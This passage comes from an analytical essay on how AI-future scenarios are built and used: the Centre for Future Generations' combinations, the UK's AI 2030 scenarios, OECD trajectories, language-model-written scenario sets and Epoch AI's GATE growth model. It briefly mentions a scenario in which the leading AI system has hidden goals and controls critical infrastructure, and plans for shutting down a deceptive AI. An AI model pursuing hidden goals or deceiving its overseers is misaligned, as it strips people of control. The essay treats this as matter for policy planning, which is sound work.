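Multiplying the number of permitted combinations in each group gives a quick check of the total. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have five permitted combinations out of eight. The two leads and the agreement have seven out of eight, and open models and guardrails have three out of four. Both outcomes are permitted for useful agents. The total is therefore 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

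Only the exclusion about the two leads rests on a contradiction. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, it is a year ahead of China, so the American lead isn't narrow. (When explaining this exclusion, the Centre describes a narrow lead as one of *at least* a year, the opposite of its own definition, which would make the two answers compatible.) Even with the right definition, the exclusion is too broad. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, there would be a clear front-runner, and the leading American developer would be less than a year ahead of China. That future is coherent, and a European government might well want to plan for it.

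A bigger problem is that the code for the open-model exclusion contradicts the Centre's description of it. The Centre writes that it left out powerful open models *without* large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. Yet it codes the exclusion as open models = 1 and guardrails = 0. A zero means that the guardrails fail, so the code removes futures with misuse and keeps those without it. Correcting the code would still leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them would be different. Even the corrected code wouldn't quite express what the Centre wanted, because its guardrails question doesn't cover safeguards on open models. The coding is probably a slip in the write-up, since one of the published endings, Decentralised Mayhem, fits the description and not the code. In that ending, a research collective strips the safeguards from an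 open model and a wave of automated hacking follows.

The Centre's alignment exclusion removes futures without automated research where the alignment answer is no. Taken literally, this has the odd result that every remaining future without automated research has a proven method for aligning AI far beyond human ability. If alignment matters little without automated research, it would be more natural to ignore the alignment answer in those futures.

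Of the 210 remaining combinations, 168 (80%) include automated research and 126 (60%) include scalable alignment. Both shares were 50% before the exclusions, and they rose without any new evidence about AI. Someone who treated the remaining combinations as equally likely would conclude that alignment will probably be solved, but only because of an exclusion meant to set alignment aside.

Other teams could reasonably exclude more combinations. In 84 of those that remain, AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do a six-step office task. This is possible because AI abilities are uneven, but it is strange enough that many analysts would exclude these combinations too, leaving 126.

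The Centre deserves credit for publishing its exclusions so that others can check them. It would have helped to label each one as inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Inconsistent futures can be excluded permanently, but implausible ones may need reconsidering when the evidence changes, and those irrelevant to the Centre may matter to someone else.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The team grouped the 210 remaining combinations into about ten scenarios, since policymakers are unlikely to read one for each. It picked out situations it thought policymakers had to consider, then asked whether changing the other factors would make a real difference to decisions. One such situation was a US–China race in which AI research is automated, the American lead is narrow and no safety agreement exists. Of the 210 combinations, 12 have these three features and US–China rivalry. They differ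 on useful agents, alignment, open models and guardrails, so a single scenario has to represent all of them or leave some out. Alignment seems too important for one scenario to cover both the cases where someone knows how to align the systems and the cases where no one does.

The Centre says it had no fixed target for the number of scenarios but aimed for at most ten to avoid overwhelming readers. The number therefore depends more on how many scenarios readers can take in than on how varied the possible futures are.

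The team then showed its drafts to 20 outside experts, who included Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* but nobody directly affiliated with industry. The drafts had assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in acute conflict. Some of the experts suggested a long standoff instead, so the published Arms Race scenario includes both endings. After competitive open models appeared in China, the team also gave its Take-Off scenario an ending with many developers in different countries. The other three scenarios are Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits; Big AI, in which a few companies dominate; and Diplomacy, in which a major incident in the late 2020s slows the growth of training runs.

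The Centre presents the five scenarios to readers using two variables, the speed of progress (fast or gradual) and the number of actors who control advanced AI (one or several). Two variables are easier to remember than nine questions, but these two have only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must have the same combination.

The scenarios also come with graphs that readers could easily mistake for a model's forecasts if they saw only the curves. The team chose a starting growth rate for the largest training run in each story, from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-Off, and reduced the rates over time. The Centre says that the figures describe the stories and that comparing the curves matters more than any single number.

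The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it, because they wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it rather than which path was more probable.

### The British scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science first did this exercise in a hurry in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team drew on more than 70 experts and sorted 27 smaller uncertainties into five large ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. The team gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then compared each outcome with the outcomes of the other uncertainties, 40 pairings in all, and discarded combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help pick the final five, which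 were meant to be diverse and interesting.

Voting for a diverse set of scenarios can leave out likely ones. If two of the thirteen scenarios were both very likely but similar, a sensible voter would keep one and give the other place to something different, even if it was less likely.

The team called the two-outcome step "an unrealistically binary simplification" and restored the detail afterwards by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5. Twelve of the 25 published scores are neither 1 nor 5. The consistency checks therefore covered only extreme versions of the scenarios, and the team had to rely on expert judgement for the intermediate scores.

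In June 2026, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the set. It makes labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, because the old scale for use combined how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations. The team updated the scales, rewrote four of the old themes, and added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, rather than sifting through all the combinations again.

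| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(Slow Burn's value for access is 2 in an annex but 3 in the scenario itself.) The numbers are positions within the range the team considered plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of 2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use.

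In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people remain better at open-ended work, and many organisations give AI little autonomy. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best closed ones, so AI is cheap and cyberattacks often get past defences. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the leading system has hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure.

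Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most instructive pair of scenarios. AI is equally capable in both and can do most of the work of a remote employee. In Augmented Growth, the law, public attitudes and shortages of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, firms automate much faster, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs. The Treasury couldn't work out which scenario to prepare for from a forecast of AI capability alone, however accurate. This is the best argument for building scenarios from several factors.

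### Stress-testing a policy

The Government Office for Science suggests three exercises: working backwards from a preferred future, testing a policy against all five scenarios, and adding shocks such as the unexpected failure of a safety check. To test a policy, officials ask which features of each scenario would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or adapt now. They also decide which developments to monitor.

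An invented example is a rule that British public services may use only open models running on computers in Britain. In Slow Burn, the rule works reasonably well because open models have gained on closed ones. In Open Frontier, the models are excellent and cheap, but criminals can use them too. In Augmented Growth, the rule is workable, though computing power is scarce. In Transformation Economy, open models are about 18 months behind the best closed ones and Britain depends on European data centres, so either services get worse or the government relaxes or drops the rule. In Take-Off, leading developers have stopped releasing open models.

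This suggests that officials should negotiate access to closed models before they need it and track how far open models lag behind. The Government Office for Science puts the current lag at around three months, so a steady rise towards 18 months would be a warning.

The Department of Health and Social Care chose three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, for an exercise of its own. It extended them further into the future and examined their effects on health services, social care, patients, staff and equality. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others, and used their answers to refine the scenarios. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it wanted to study how the health system would use it, and so left out both scenarios in which progress slows. The exercise could therefore identify where plans are too cautious, but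 it was poorly suited to identifying where a hospital might spend heavily on AI that disappoints.

The published case study gives no example of a policy that the department changed as a result. The Government Office for Science says that departments across Whitehall have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies and that the set is in regular demand, but it doesn't cite a changed policy either. Officials may have changed plans without publishing the fact, and an exercise that confirms a good plan is also useful. Still, there is little public evidence on whether using these scenarios improves decisions.

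### Why five scenarios are not five equal chances

The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its report, and the Centre also declined to give them, but readers who see five scenarios may assume that each has a 20% chance. (A later section describes experiments on how people read scenarios that have no probabilities.) In the 2023 British set, two of the five scenarios scored 5 for capability. The 2026 team merged them because they overlapped, so now only one does. Treating the scenarios in each set as equally likely would misleadingly suggest that the chance of extremely capable AI fell from 40% to 20% over three years in which, according to the office, AI capabilities advanced dramatically.

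Attaching better numbers to the same stories would not be enough to fix this. For probabilities to add up to 100%, the outcomes must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The British scenarios overlap by design, and the office expects the real future to combine elements of several or to move from one to another. Each story is also, like *AI 2027*, too detailed to come true exactly as written. A forecaster could estimate how likely the world of 2030 is to resemble each scenario most closely, and those probabilities could add up to 100%, but someone would first have to define resemblance.

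The scenarios also assume no new action by the British government, which the 2025 report itself calls implausible. The assumption makes sense for testing policies, since it is hard to test a new AI law in a scenario that already includes one. The original team also deliberately excluded largely favourable scenarios, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. None of its five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation. Someone who treated them as a representative sample would conclude that strong cooperation never happens, but it is missing because the team chose to present difficult futures.

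Officials may start counting scenarios again during stress-testing. The Government Office for Science suggests that they might give priority to actions that are useful in more than one scenario. This is reasonable for cheap actions, such as teaching civil servants to use AI safely, but less so for preparing for rare disasters. A plan for shutting down a deceptive AI system would be essential in Take-Off but of little use in most of the other scenarios, so counting would rank it low however bad the disaster was. Officials do better to ask, as RAND's analysts did with Safety Valve, how likely that one scenario would have to be for the plan to be worth its cost.

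### What yes-or-no answers hide

Yes-or-no answers limit the number of combinations, since nine factors with three possible answers each would produce 19,683. But each answer depends on a threshold. Under the Centre's definitions, a company is a clear front-runner if it is 12 months ahead of its rivals but not if it is 11 months ahead, although no government would treat the two cases very differently. The guardrails count as having failed if misuse kills more than a million people, causes over $100 billion in damage, or shifts an election result by more than 3%, so a single "no" covers three outcomes that call for very different preparations.

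Thresholds also become outdated as training runs grow. When the Centre wrote its scenarios, it estimated that the largest training run of 2024 had used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so an open model above 10²⁷ would have used more than twice the computing power of any existing model. The Centre also cites a projection that runs of 10²⁹ operations will be feasible by 2030, when a model just over the threshold could have used a hundredth of the computing power of the largest one. The answer would still be yes, but the model might no longer be powerful by the standards of the day or pose the danger the Centre had in mind.

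Five-point scales reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the British scheme, a policy might work at an adoption score of 3 and fail at 4, and the report can't show where between the two it starts to fail. With the ministry's model, the analysts could find the exact point at which waiting starts to fail. Scenarios written in words can include treaties and public anger, but they can't locate a point of failure that precisely. An analyst could use both, choosing the situation from the scenarios and finding the point of failure with a model.

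### Four speeds of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, took a simpler approach for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Their four scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They give a historical parallel for each of the first three. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, the discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, and computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades. They also set out reasons for and against the scenarios' plausibility, more systematically than the British and Brussels reports do. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence rules out none of the four.

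When scenarios are ordered from slow to fast progress, officials can start at the slow end and work out how fast progress must be before a plan fails. They can't do this with the five British scenarios, which can't be ordered this way. But a single scale doesn't capture the possibility that AI may improve unevenly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add two variants to each scenario, such as one in which AI becomes very capable on a computer but not in the physical world.

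Putting numbers on the scenarios made them easier to check, and one number was out of date by the time it was published. In the stalled scenario, AI in mid-2030 can complete software tasks that take a human expert four hours, with at least a 50% chance of success. Hobbs and colleagues got this figure by doubling the measured level, using information up to October 2025. According to the Government Office for Science, the best models had reached 12 hours on the same kind of measure by February 2026, when the paper came out. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the paper describes. The British team, writing a few months later, did not include a stall, and even in its slowest scenario AI improves well past 2026.

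According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026. This doesn't show that the scenarios led any government to act differently.

The three sets of scenarios share contributors, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's scenarios and is listed among the external experts who advised on or reviewed the 2026 British set. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence advised both the Centre and the British team. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few experts have the relevant knowledge, but all three sets could omit a possibility that this small community overlooks.

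### Asking experts for likelihoods

An earlier paper, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), surveyed experts from the public and private sectors about both the likelihood and the impact of possible developments in AI. The experts were more confident about a future with many interacting AI systems than about one with a single very powerful agent, and were concerned about AI that fails to share human goals or seeks influence. The survey predates the public excitement over ChatGPT, so its ratings are now mainly of historical interest.

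Collecting both ratings distinguishes a future that experts consider unlikely but disastrous from one they consider likely but mild. Readers of the Brussels and British sets have to guess which is which. But ratings of separate developments don't give the probability of a scenario that combines them. If automated research and a US–China race each have a 50% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how the two are related. Assigning probabilities to all 512 combinations of the Centre's nine factors would take 511 separate estimates. Asking experts about each factor gives nine, and asking about every pair as well brings the total to 45.

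A ministry testing one plan needs far fewer probability estimates. If the plan fails only when AI research is automated and no safety agreement exists, the ministry can ask experts how likely automated research is, and how likely it is that no agreement would exist if research were automated. Multiplying the two answers gives the probability that the plan fails, whatever the other seven factors turn out to be.

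## Using language models to write large sets of scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations turned its 210 combinations into only ten endings, but a language model could write a story for each combination in an afternoon. Researchers have used language models to write scenarios, rate them, and replace the experts who supply the assumptions. However, a set of a thousand generated scenarios can describe far fewer than a thousand different futures.

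### From 119 human stories to thousands of rewrites

The main example about AI began with human writers. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) paid 156 residents of EU countries, split equally among news consumers, content creators and technology workers, to each write a short story about how generative AI might harm the news environment within five years. They discarded 20 stories as off-topic and 17 as possibly written by AI, which left 119. They sorted the harms into ten themes and 50 specific types within them. News consumers wrote most about personal well-being and distrust of the news, while content creators focused on the quality of journalism.

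*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) then used the language model GPT-4 to write stories about those harms, set in the United States in 2029, and to rewrite each story as if the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act were in force. A panel of 234 people rated the rewritten stories as less severe, by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), the team asked members of the public what they would do about such harms and had others rate the proposals.

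Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) combined these elements in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They used three harms (political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism), three of the GPT-4 stories for each harm, and 62 different interventions that the public had proposed. One proposal was that publishers should fact-check every news story. A policy could contain any selection of the interventions proposed for a harm. Political manipulation had 31 interventions, which allow 2³¹ possible policies, or just over two billion. The four authors judged nine of the 31 legally or technically unworkable, but the remaining 22 still allow about 4.2 million policies.

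For each policy they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the three stories as if the policy were law, then rated the results. A genetic algorithm chose which policies to test. It starts with random policies, combines parts of those that score well, makes occasional random changes, and repeats. To set the scales, the team first scored 1,000 random policies for each harm, which alone implies 9,000 rewritten stories. A policy's score was

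F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the fall in rated harm, C is the total cost as judged by the authors, and D is the average public support for the interventions. The weights α, β and γ express what a policymaker cares about. The table gives averages across the three harms.

| What the weights favour | Interventions chosen | Fall in severity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
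| Harm reduction and low cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Mostly harm reduction, with some weight on cost and support | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

Eleven interventions reduced rated severity by only 0.09 points more than three did. But the very short list in the last row follows partly from the formula, so it does not show that one measure is enough. The formula adds up costs, so every extra intervention counts against a policy. It also averages support, so adding anything less popular than the favourite lowers that average. The team used an average to avoid rewarding policies that include everything.

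### How far to trust the ratings

People could not rate thousands of stories, so the team prompted o3-mini to play a panel of five judges and adjusted the prompt until its ratings resembled human ones. On 18 test stories rated by 109 people, the correlation between o3-mini's ratings and the average human rating was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude (how many people the harm affects) and 0.62 for plausibility. With only 18 stories, the true correlation for plausibility could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Human raters also agreed very little with one another, so at best o3-mini predicts an average opinion.

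A bigger problem is that the language model's rewrite determines whether the policy works in the story. In one unemployment story, a journalist named Jenna has lost her job to AI. In a version rewritten for two interventions (a stronger human element in journalism and less AI in news stories), Jenna still doesn't have her old job. But the story now describes her redundancy as the "shifting demands of the industry", and she is enjoying a heartfelt article about a farmer. A reader could easily rate this version as less severe, although Jenna is no better off.

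The search adds to this problem by selecting the policies whose rewrites happened to get the best ratings, so their scores are probably too high. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and offer the results as a starting point for discussion. That is a fair use of the results, because officials have a reason to properly examine an intervention that keeps ranking first under different weights.

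The study also explores plans much more widely than futures. It tested every policy on political manipulation against the same three stories, so a policy that would fail in a fourth kind of future could still win. The team set a minimum plausibility score of 3 out of 5, but fewer than 0.1% of cases fell below it. They had told o3-mini that most solid cases score 4, so the filter was unlikely to remove many.

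### Combinations that support themselves

This procedure doesn't check whether the parts of a story fit together. Morphological analysis does this by ruling out incompatible pairs. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, uses finer judgements. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, often from −3 to +3. For a given combination of states, one for each factor, an algorithm adds up the scores that each possible state of a factor receives from the other factors' states in the combination. The combination is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed.

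Here is an invented example with two factors, the pace of AI progress and the strictness of AI regulation. The experts think light rules speed up progress, and fast progress makes companies rich enough to lobby against strict rules.

| Given this state | Fast progress | Slow progress | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | +2 | −2 | | |
| Strict rules | −1 | +1 | | |
| Fast progress | | | +1 | −1 |
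| Slow progress | | | −1 | +1 |

Fast progress and light rules support each other. Light rules give fast progress +2 and slow progress −2, so progress stays fast. Fast progress gives light rules +1 and strict rules −1, so the rules stay light. Slow progress and strict rules also support each other, but the other two combinations are inconsistent. For instance, if progress is fast and the rules are strict, the rules give slow progress +1 and fast progress −1, so progress doesn't stay fast.

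Suppose another expert thinks that fast progress alarms voters, and scores its effect as +2 for strict rules and −2 for light ones. Then only slow progress with strict rules is consistent. If the expert also thinks that slow progress makes legislators relax, scoring +1 for light rules and −1 for strict ones, no combination is consistent. If we start from fast progress and light rules, the rules tighten, progress slows, the rules loosen, progress speeds up, and the cycle repeats.

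When there are several factors, their scores are added together. If a chip shortage gives slow progress +3 and fast progress −3, then combining it with light rules gives slow progress a total of +1 and fast progress a total of −1, so the shortage outweighs the rules.

A consistent combination may still be unlikely, and even an inconsistent one could occur. For example, fast progress and strict rules could coexist for several years before the rules took effect, and a government might care most about those years.

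### Simulated experts, then shocks

The scoring takes a lot of work, since fifteen factors with three states each need 1,890 scores. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model to do the scoring. They applied the method to Germany's energy transition to 2050, and a follow-up study, also about energy, uses the same scores. Neither study makes any claim about the future of AI.

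The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview play five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and European affairs. They instructed it to have the experts argue, note any dissent, and then agree on each score and their confidence in it. The researchers ran the resulting system 10,000 times in five-year steps. In each run, they drew the scores at random around the agreed values, with a wider spread where confidence was low, and added random shocks. Ten simulated stakeholders then chose one of four candidate paths, and three simulated modellers turned it into numbers such as carbon prices.

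The process takes days instead of months and leaves a transcript of more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the reason given for any score. Few human workshops leave such a record. But the five experts are all the same model, trained on the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who learned the subject separately. Ross and Ross mention that a different AI model could play each expert, which would help if the models make different errors. The stakeholders were also instructed to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions, so their choice of such a path is not evidence that Germany will reach net zero.

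With 10,000 runs, the sampling error in any share is at most about one percentage point. This precision is misleading because every run starts from the same 1,890 scores. If Gemini's scores are too optimistic about power grids, that error affects all 10,000 runs.

In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) examined how much the results depend on those scores. He ran four types of set-up, with 500 runs for each set-up. One type adds a strong shock in 2030, another compares three versions of the scores, and a third applies only ordinary random disturbances. In the fourth, he redrew the scores every period, with a spread that grows sixfold from 2025 to 2050.

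With the original scores, most runs would have ended in the same state, with net-zero emissions, a strong grid and high investment, if the factors had kept adjusting until they settled. Ross therefore stopped the adjustment after seven steps in each period, so some of the variety in his results comes from stopping early. High emissions in 2050 almost never occurred unless he redrew the scores, and even then they occurred in only 14 of 500 runs (2.8%).

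Ross warns that such shares are not probabilities of scenarios. The 14 runs are still useful because analysts can find out which altered scores led to high emissions and ask human specialists about those first, which would be much less work than checking all 1,890. Their answers would also help show whether the tendency towards net zero comes from the German energy system or from how Gemini represents it.

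### What repeated prompting samples

A language model writes text by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Sending the same prompt a thousand times produces a sample of what the model tends to write, given its training data, the prompt and the settings. If 300 of the thousand scenarios include a cyberattack, the model includes one about 30% of the time for that prompt. That share can differ from the real likelihood of a cyberattack, because the model learned from what people wrote, and people write more about some dangers than others for many reasons besides likelihood.

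In 2024, Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten stories about harm to well-being, without naming a specific harm. Nine involved mental harm, two addiction, two reputational damage, and none physical harm. The human writers of 2023 had included physical harm, in some cases suicide. The absence of physical harm from GPT-4's stories doesn't mean its probability is zero. The human frequencies aren't probabilities either, because the task asked only for negative effects.

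Repeating the same prompt is a slow way to find rare ideas. If a theme appears in one story in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 stories to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model never writes about the theme in response to that prompt, generating more stories won't help.

Readers can easily miss the repetition because each text may be good on its own. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared short scenarios by these models with scenarios by people. GPT-4's set had the least varied vocabulary, yet experts could not tell which scenarios came from machines. A version of GPT-3 trained further on human scenarios produced much more varied text. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the sameness was once obvious enough that Kieslich and colleagues treated ChatGPT's usual story structure as one of four warning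 signs that a participant had used it.

Counting different words is a crude measure of diversity, because changing the names and towns in a scenario raises the count without adding an idea. Measuring how many short word sequences two scenarios share detects copied phrasing, but misses the same plot told in new words. For planning, it's more useful to record what happens in each scenario and count the kinds of event the whole set covers.

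### Choosing the future before writing the story

GPT-4's own choices were narrow, so Barnett and colleagues named each of the 50 types of harm in turn and asked for three pairs of stories about each, which let them control how often each harm appeared. An analyst could do the same with several factors, taking their values from a list of permitted combinations or a Latin hypercube and asking the model only to write a matching story. If the analyst drew those values from stated probabilities, the share of stories with each value would reflect those probabilities rather than the model's tendencies.

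This works only if the stories match their assignments. Two of the researchers independently checked all 150 pairs, and 11 of the 50 types failed. Stories meant to be about accountability or attribution ended up covering misinformation and bias instead. Every accepted story about social cohesion involved some polarisation, whether or not the prompt mentioned it. GPT-4 produced no adequate stories about discrimination, and the researchers suspect content moderation was the cause.

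Once someone has recorded each story's factor values, software can measure the distance between stories and reject near-duplicates. The simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the number of factors on which two scenarios differ. Ross uses it to measure how far a run is from settling, but it works equally well for comparing stories. Among the British government's scenarios, Transformation Economy has a Hamming distance of five from both Augmented Growth and Take-Off, because it differs from each on five of the six scales. But the Hamming distance ignores the size of each difference. If we count steps along the scales instead, Transformation Economy is ten steps from Augmented Growth and eight from Take-Off.

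Distances show whether the stories differ on the listed factors, but they can't reveal a factor that nobody listed. The 50 harms came from human writers, an outside check that a team starting with a model's own list doesn't have. Such a team could at least ask people from different backgrounds to write stories before seeing the model's, then look for anything the model left out.

Language models may also make it easier to vary a simulation's structure, which people usually have to rewrite by hand. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain descriptions of a problem into working simulations, including factors drawn from different points of view. People checked and corrected the output at each of four steps, and after a few rounds the method produced acceptable programs for a lake-pollution problem and an electricity market. The lake problem is a standard benchmark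 with public code that may have been in ChatGPT's training data, so the electricity market was the harder test.

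## Economic models of automation run across ranges of assumptions

Economists have equations for part of what scenario writers tell in words: how automation raises output, and how output pays for more automation. *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, turns that loop into a model of the world economy. Anyone can change its inputs on a public website and watch the future change. Epoch AI calls the results conditional forecasts, meaning that they follow from the chosen assumptions, and says they are not its own predictions. (Erdil, who started the project, is the researcher who disagrees with Kokotajlo in the first section.)

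### How GATE works

The loop starts with spending on chips, which adds computing power, and spending on research, which makes chips and software more efficient, with diminishing returns. At the default settings, doubling the software research budget speeds up software progress by only about 10%, and each doubling of software efficiency slows further progress by about 20%. Computing power multiplied by software efficiency gives "effective compute". Some of it is used to train AI systems and the rest to run them.

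Systems trained with more effective compute can do more kinds of work. Let C be the effective compute behind the most capable system, including an allowance for letting it reason for longer. Below a threshold C₀, AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks. Once C reaches C₁, it can do all of them. In between, the share is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

By default, C₀ is about 10^30.6 operations and C₁ is 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in C adds about 15 percentage points to f.

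Next, let xᵢ be the labour going into task i. It includes AI workers if AI can do the task, and only people if it can't. Effective labour E and world output Y are

E = (average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × K^0.35 × E^0.65

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant. The number ρ (rho) is always negative, so plenty of one kind of work cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. If AI could write unlimited software but not lay bricks, bricklaying would hold the economy back. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

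A single imaginary planner makes all the decisions. Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital, and divides effective compute between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximize a typical household's satisfaction from consumption over time, with later years counting for less.

Users can change more than thirty inputs. These are some of the important ones:

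| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| C₁, the effective compute needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Share of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to C₁ (in powers of ten) over which automation rises | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| ρ, how well one task substitutes for another | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Highest possible software efficiency, compared with 2025 | 10,000 times | 50 to 100 million times |
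| Yearly discount on future consumption | 5% | 3% to 7% |

The range for C₁ alone spans a factor of 100 million. Its default value comes from an earlier estimate based partly on the human brain and evolution, and Erdil and colleagues call it highly uncertain.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars in the first year

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) describes growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year while automation is under way. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's default run, annual growth passes 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% when it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. In the same run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a result Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

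The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. In GATE's starting inputs, actual yearly spending on AI computing, chip research and AI software research totals about $305 billion, so the planner spends roughly 80 times as much. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including companies that capture only part of the benefits and investors who expect regulation, but they can't identify the main one. They conclude that the world may be investing too little, but acknowledge that the model could equally be leaving out something investors can see.

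The size of that investment also affects the growth results. Suppose AI workers are so plentiful that only the remaining human tasks limit output, and that people move freely into those tasks. If ordinary capital stays the same, going from 10% to 30% automation raises output by about half, which is growth of 23% a year if it takes two years and about 4% a year if it takes ten. A reader who accepts GATE's production equations but not its $25 trillion investment therefore has little reason to expect 20% growth at 30% automation.

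How much the bottlenecks matter depends on ρ. The table shows how far effective labour can rise above its no-automation level if AI workers are plentiful and people are free to move.

| Share of tasks AI can do | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.65 (default) | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 64 times | 5.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 1 million times | 345 times | 16 times |
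| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The choice of ρ makes a large difference at 30% automation but none at 100%, when no human tasks are left to cause a bottleneck.

Potlogea and Ho also tried three optional additions that slow growth: investors capture only part of the benefit of research, investors doubt how far automation can go, and workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks. The first barely changed the planner's initial investment, but adding investors' doubts cut it from 24% to about 15% of world output. With all three, the economy grew 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak in the twentieth century.

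Growth still became explosive near full automation, largely because none of the three additions stops the economy from reaching 100% automation (bottom row of the table), at which point anyone with enough chips can produce more labour. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the finding is robust than Potlogea and Ho suggest. They have better support for their more cautious conclusion that people who are almost certain that explosive growth is impossible, or almost certain that it will happen, are too confident.

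### Doubts that never come true

The addition that models investors' doubts gives the planner several possible automation curves, each with a probability. The curves are identical at first, but one continues to 100% while the others level off earlier. The planner chooses the investment plan with the best expected result, and rules out a curve once automation rises past the point where that curve levels off.

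Suppose the planner starts with a 50% probability that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, a 30% probability that it will stop at 60%, and a 20% probability that it will reach 100%. Once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, the planner rules out the first possibility. The remaining probabilities add up to 50%, so the planner doubles them to 60% and 40%. When AI passes 60% of tasks, the planner becomes certain of full automation.

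The planner's doubts about full automation are always wrong, because the true curve reaches 100% in every run. Erdil and colleagues built the model this way to study the transition to full automation. The doubts can delay automation by delaying investment, but GATE can't produce anything like the OECD's stalled scenario.

The planner's 50% chance of a plateau is an assumption about how investors behave, like the discount rate, and not Epoch AI's estimate of how likely a plateau is. An analyst who was sure that full automation was coming could still set it to 50% to see how much nervous investors would delay automation. An analyst who thought a plateau quite likely in reality would need to run the model with several versions of the true curve, which the equations allow.

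Analysts can also doubt the rest of the model. GATE probably makes growth too fast by ignoring shortages of training data and by assuming that software can replace a bricklayer without a robot. It makes growth too slow by leaving out AI's ability to speed up research in other fields. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub argued that the way people and AI work together is likely to change substantially over the period, whereas GATE describes it with fixed equations. The planner can't learn about any of this because its beliefs cover only the automation curve.

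### Taxing an AI company abroad

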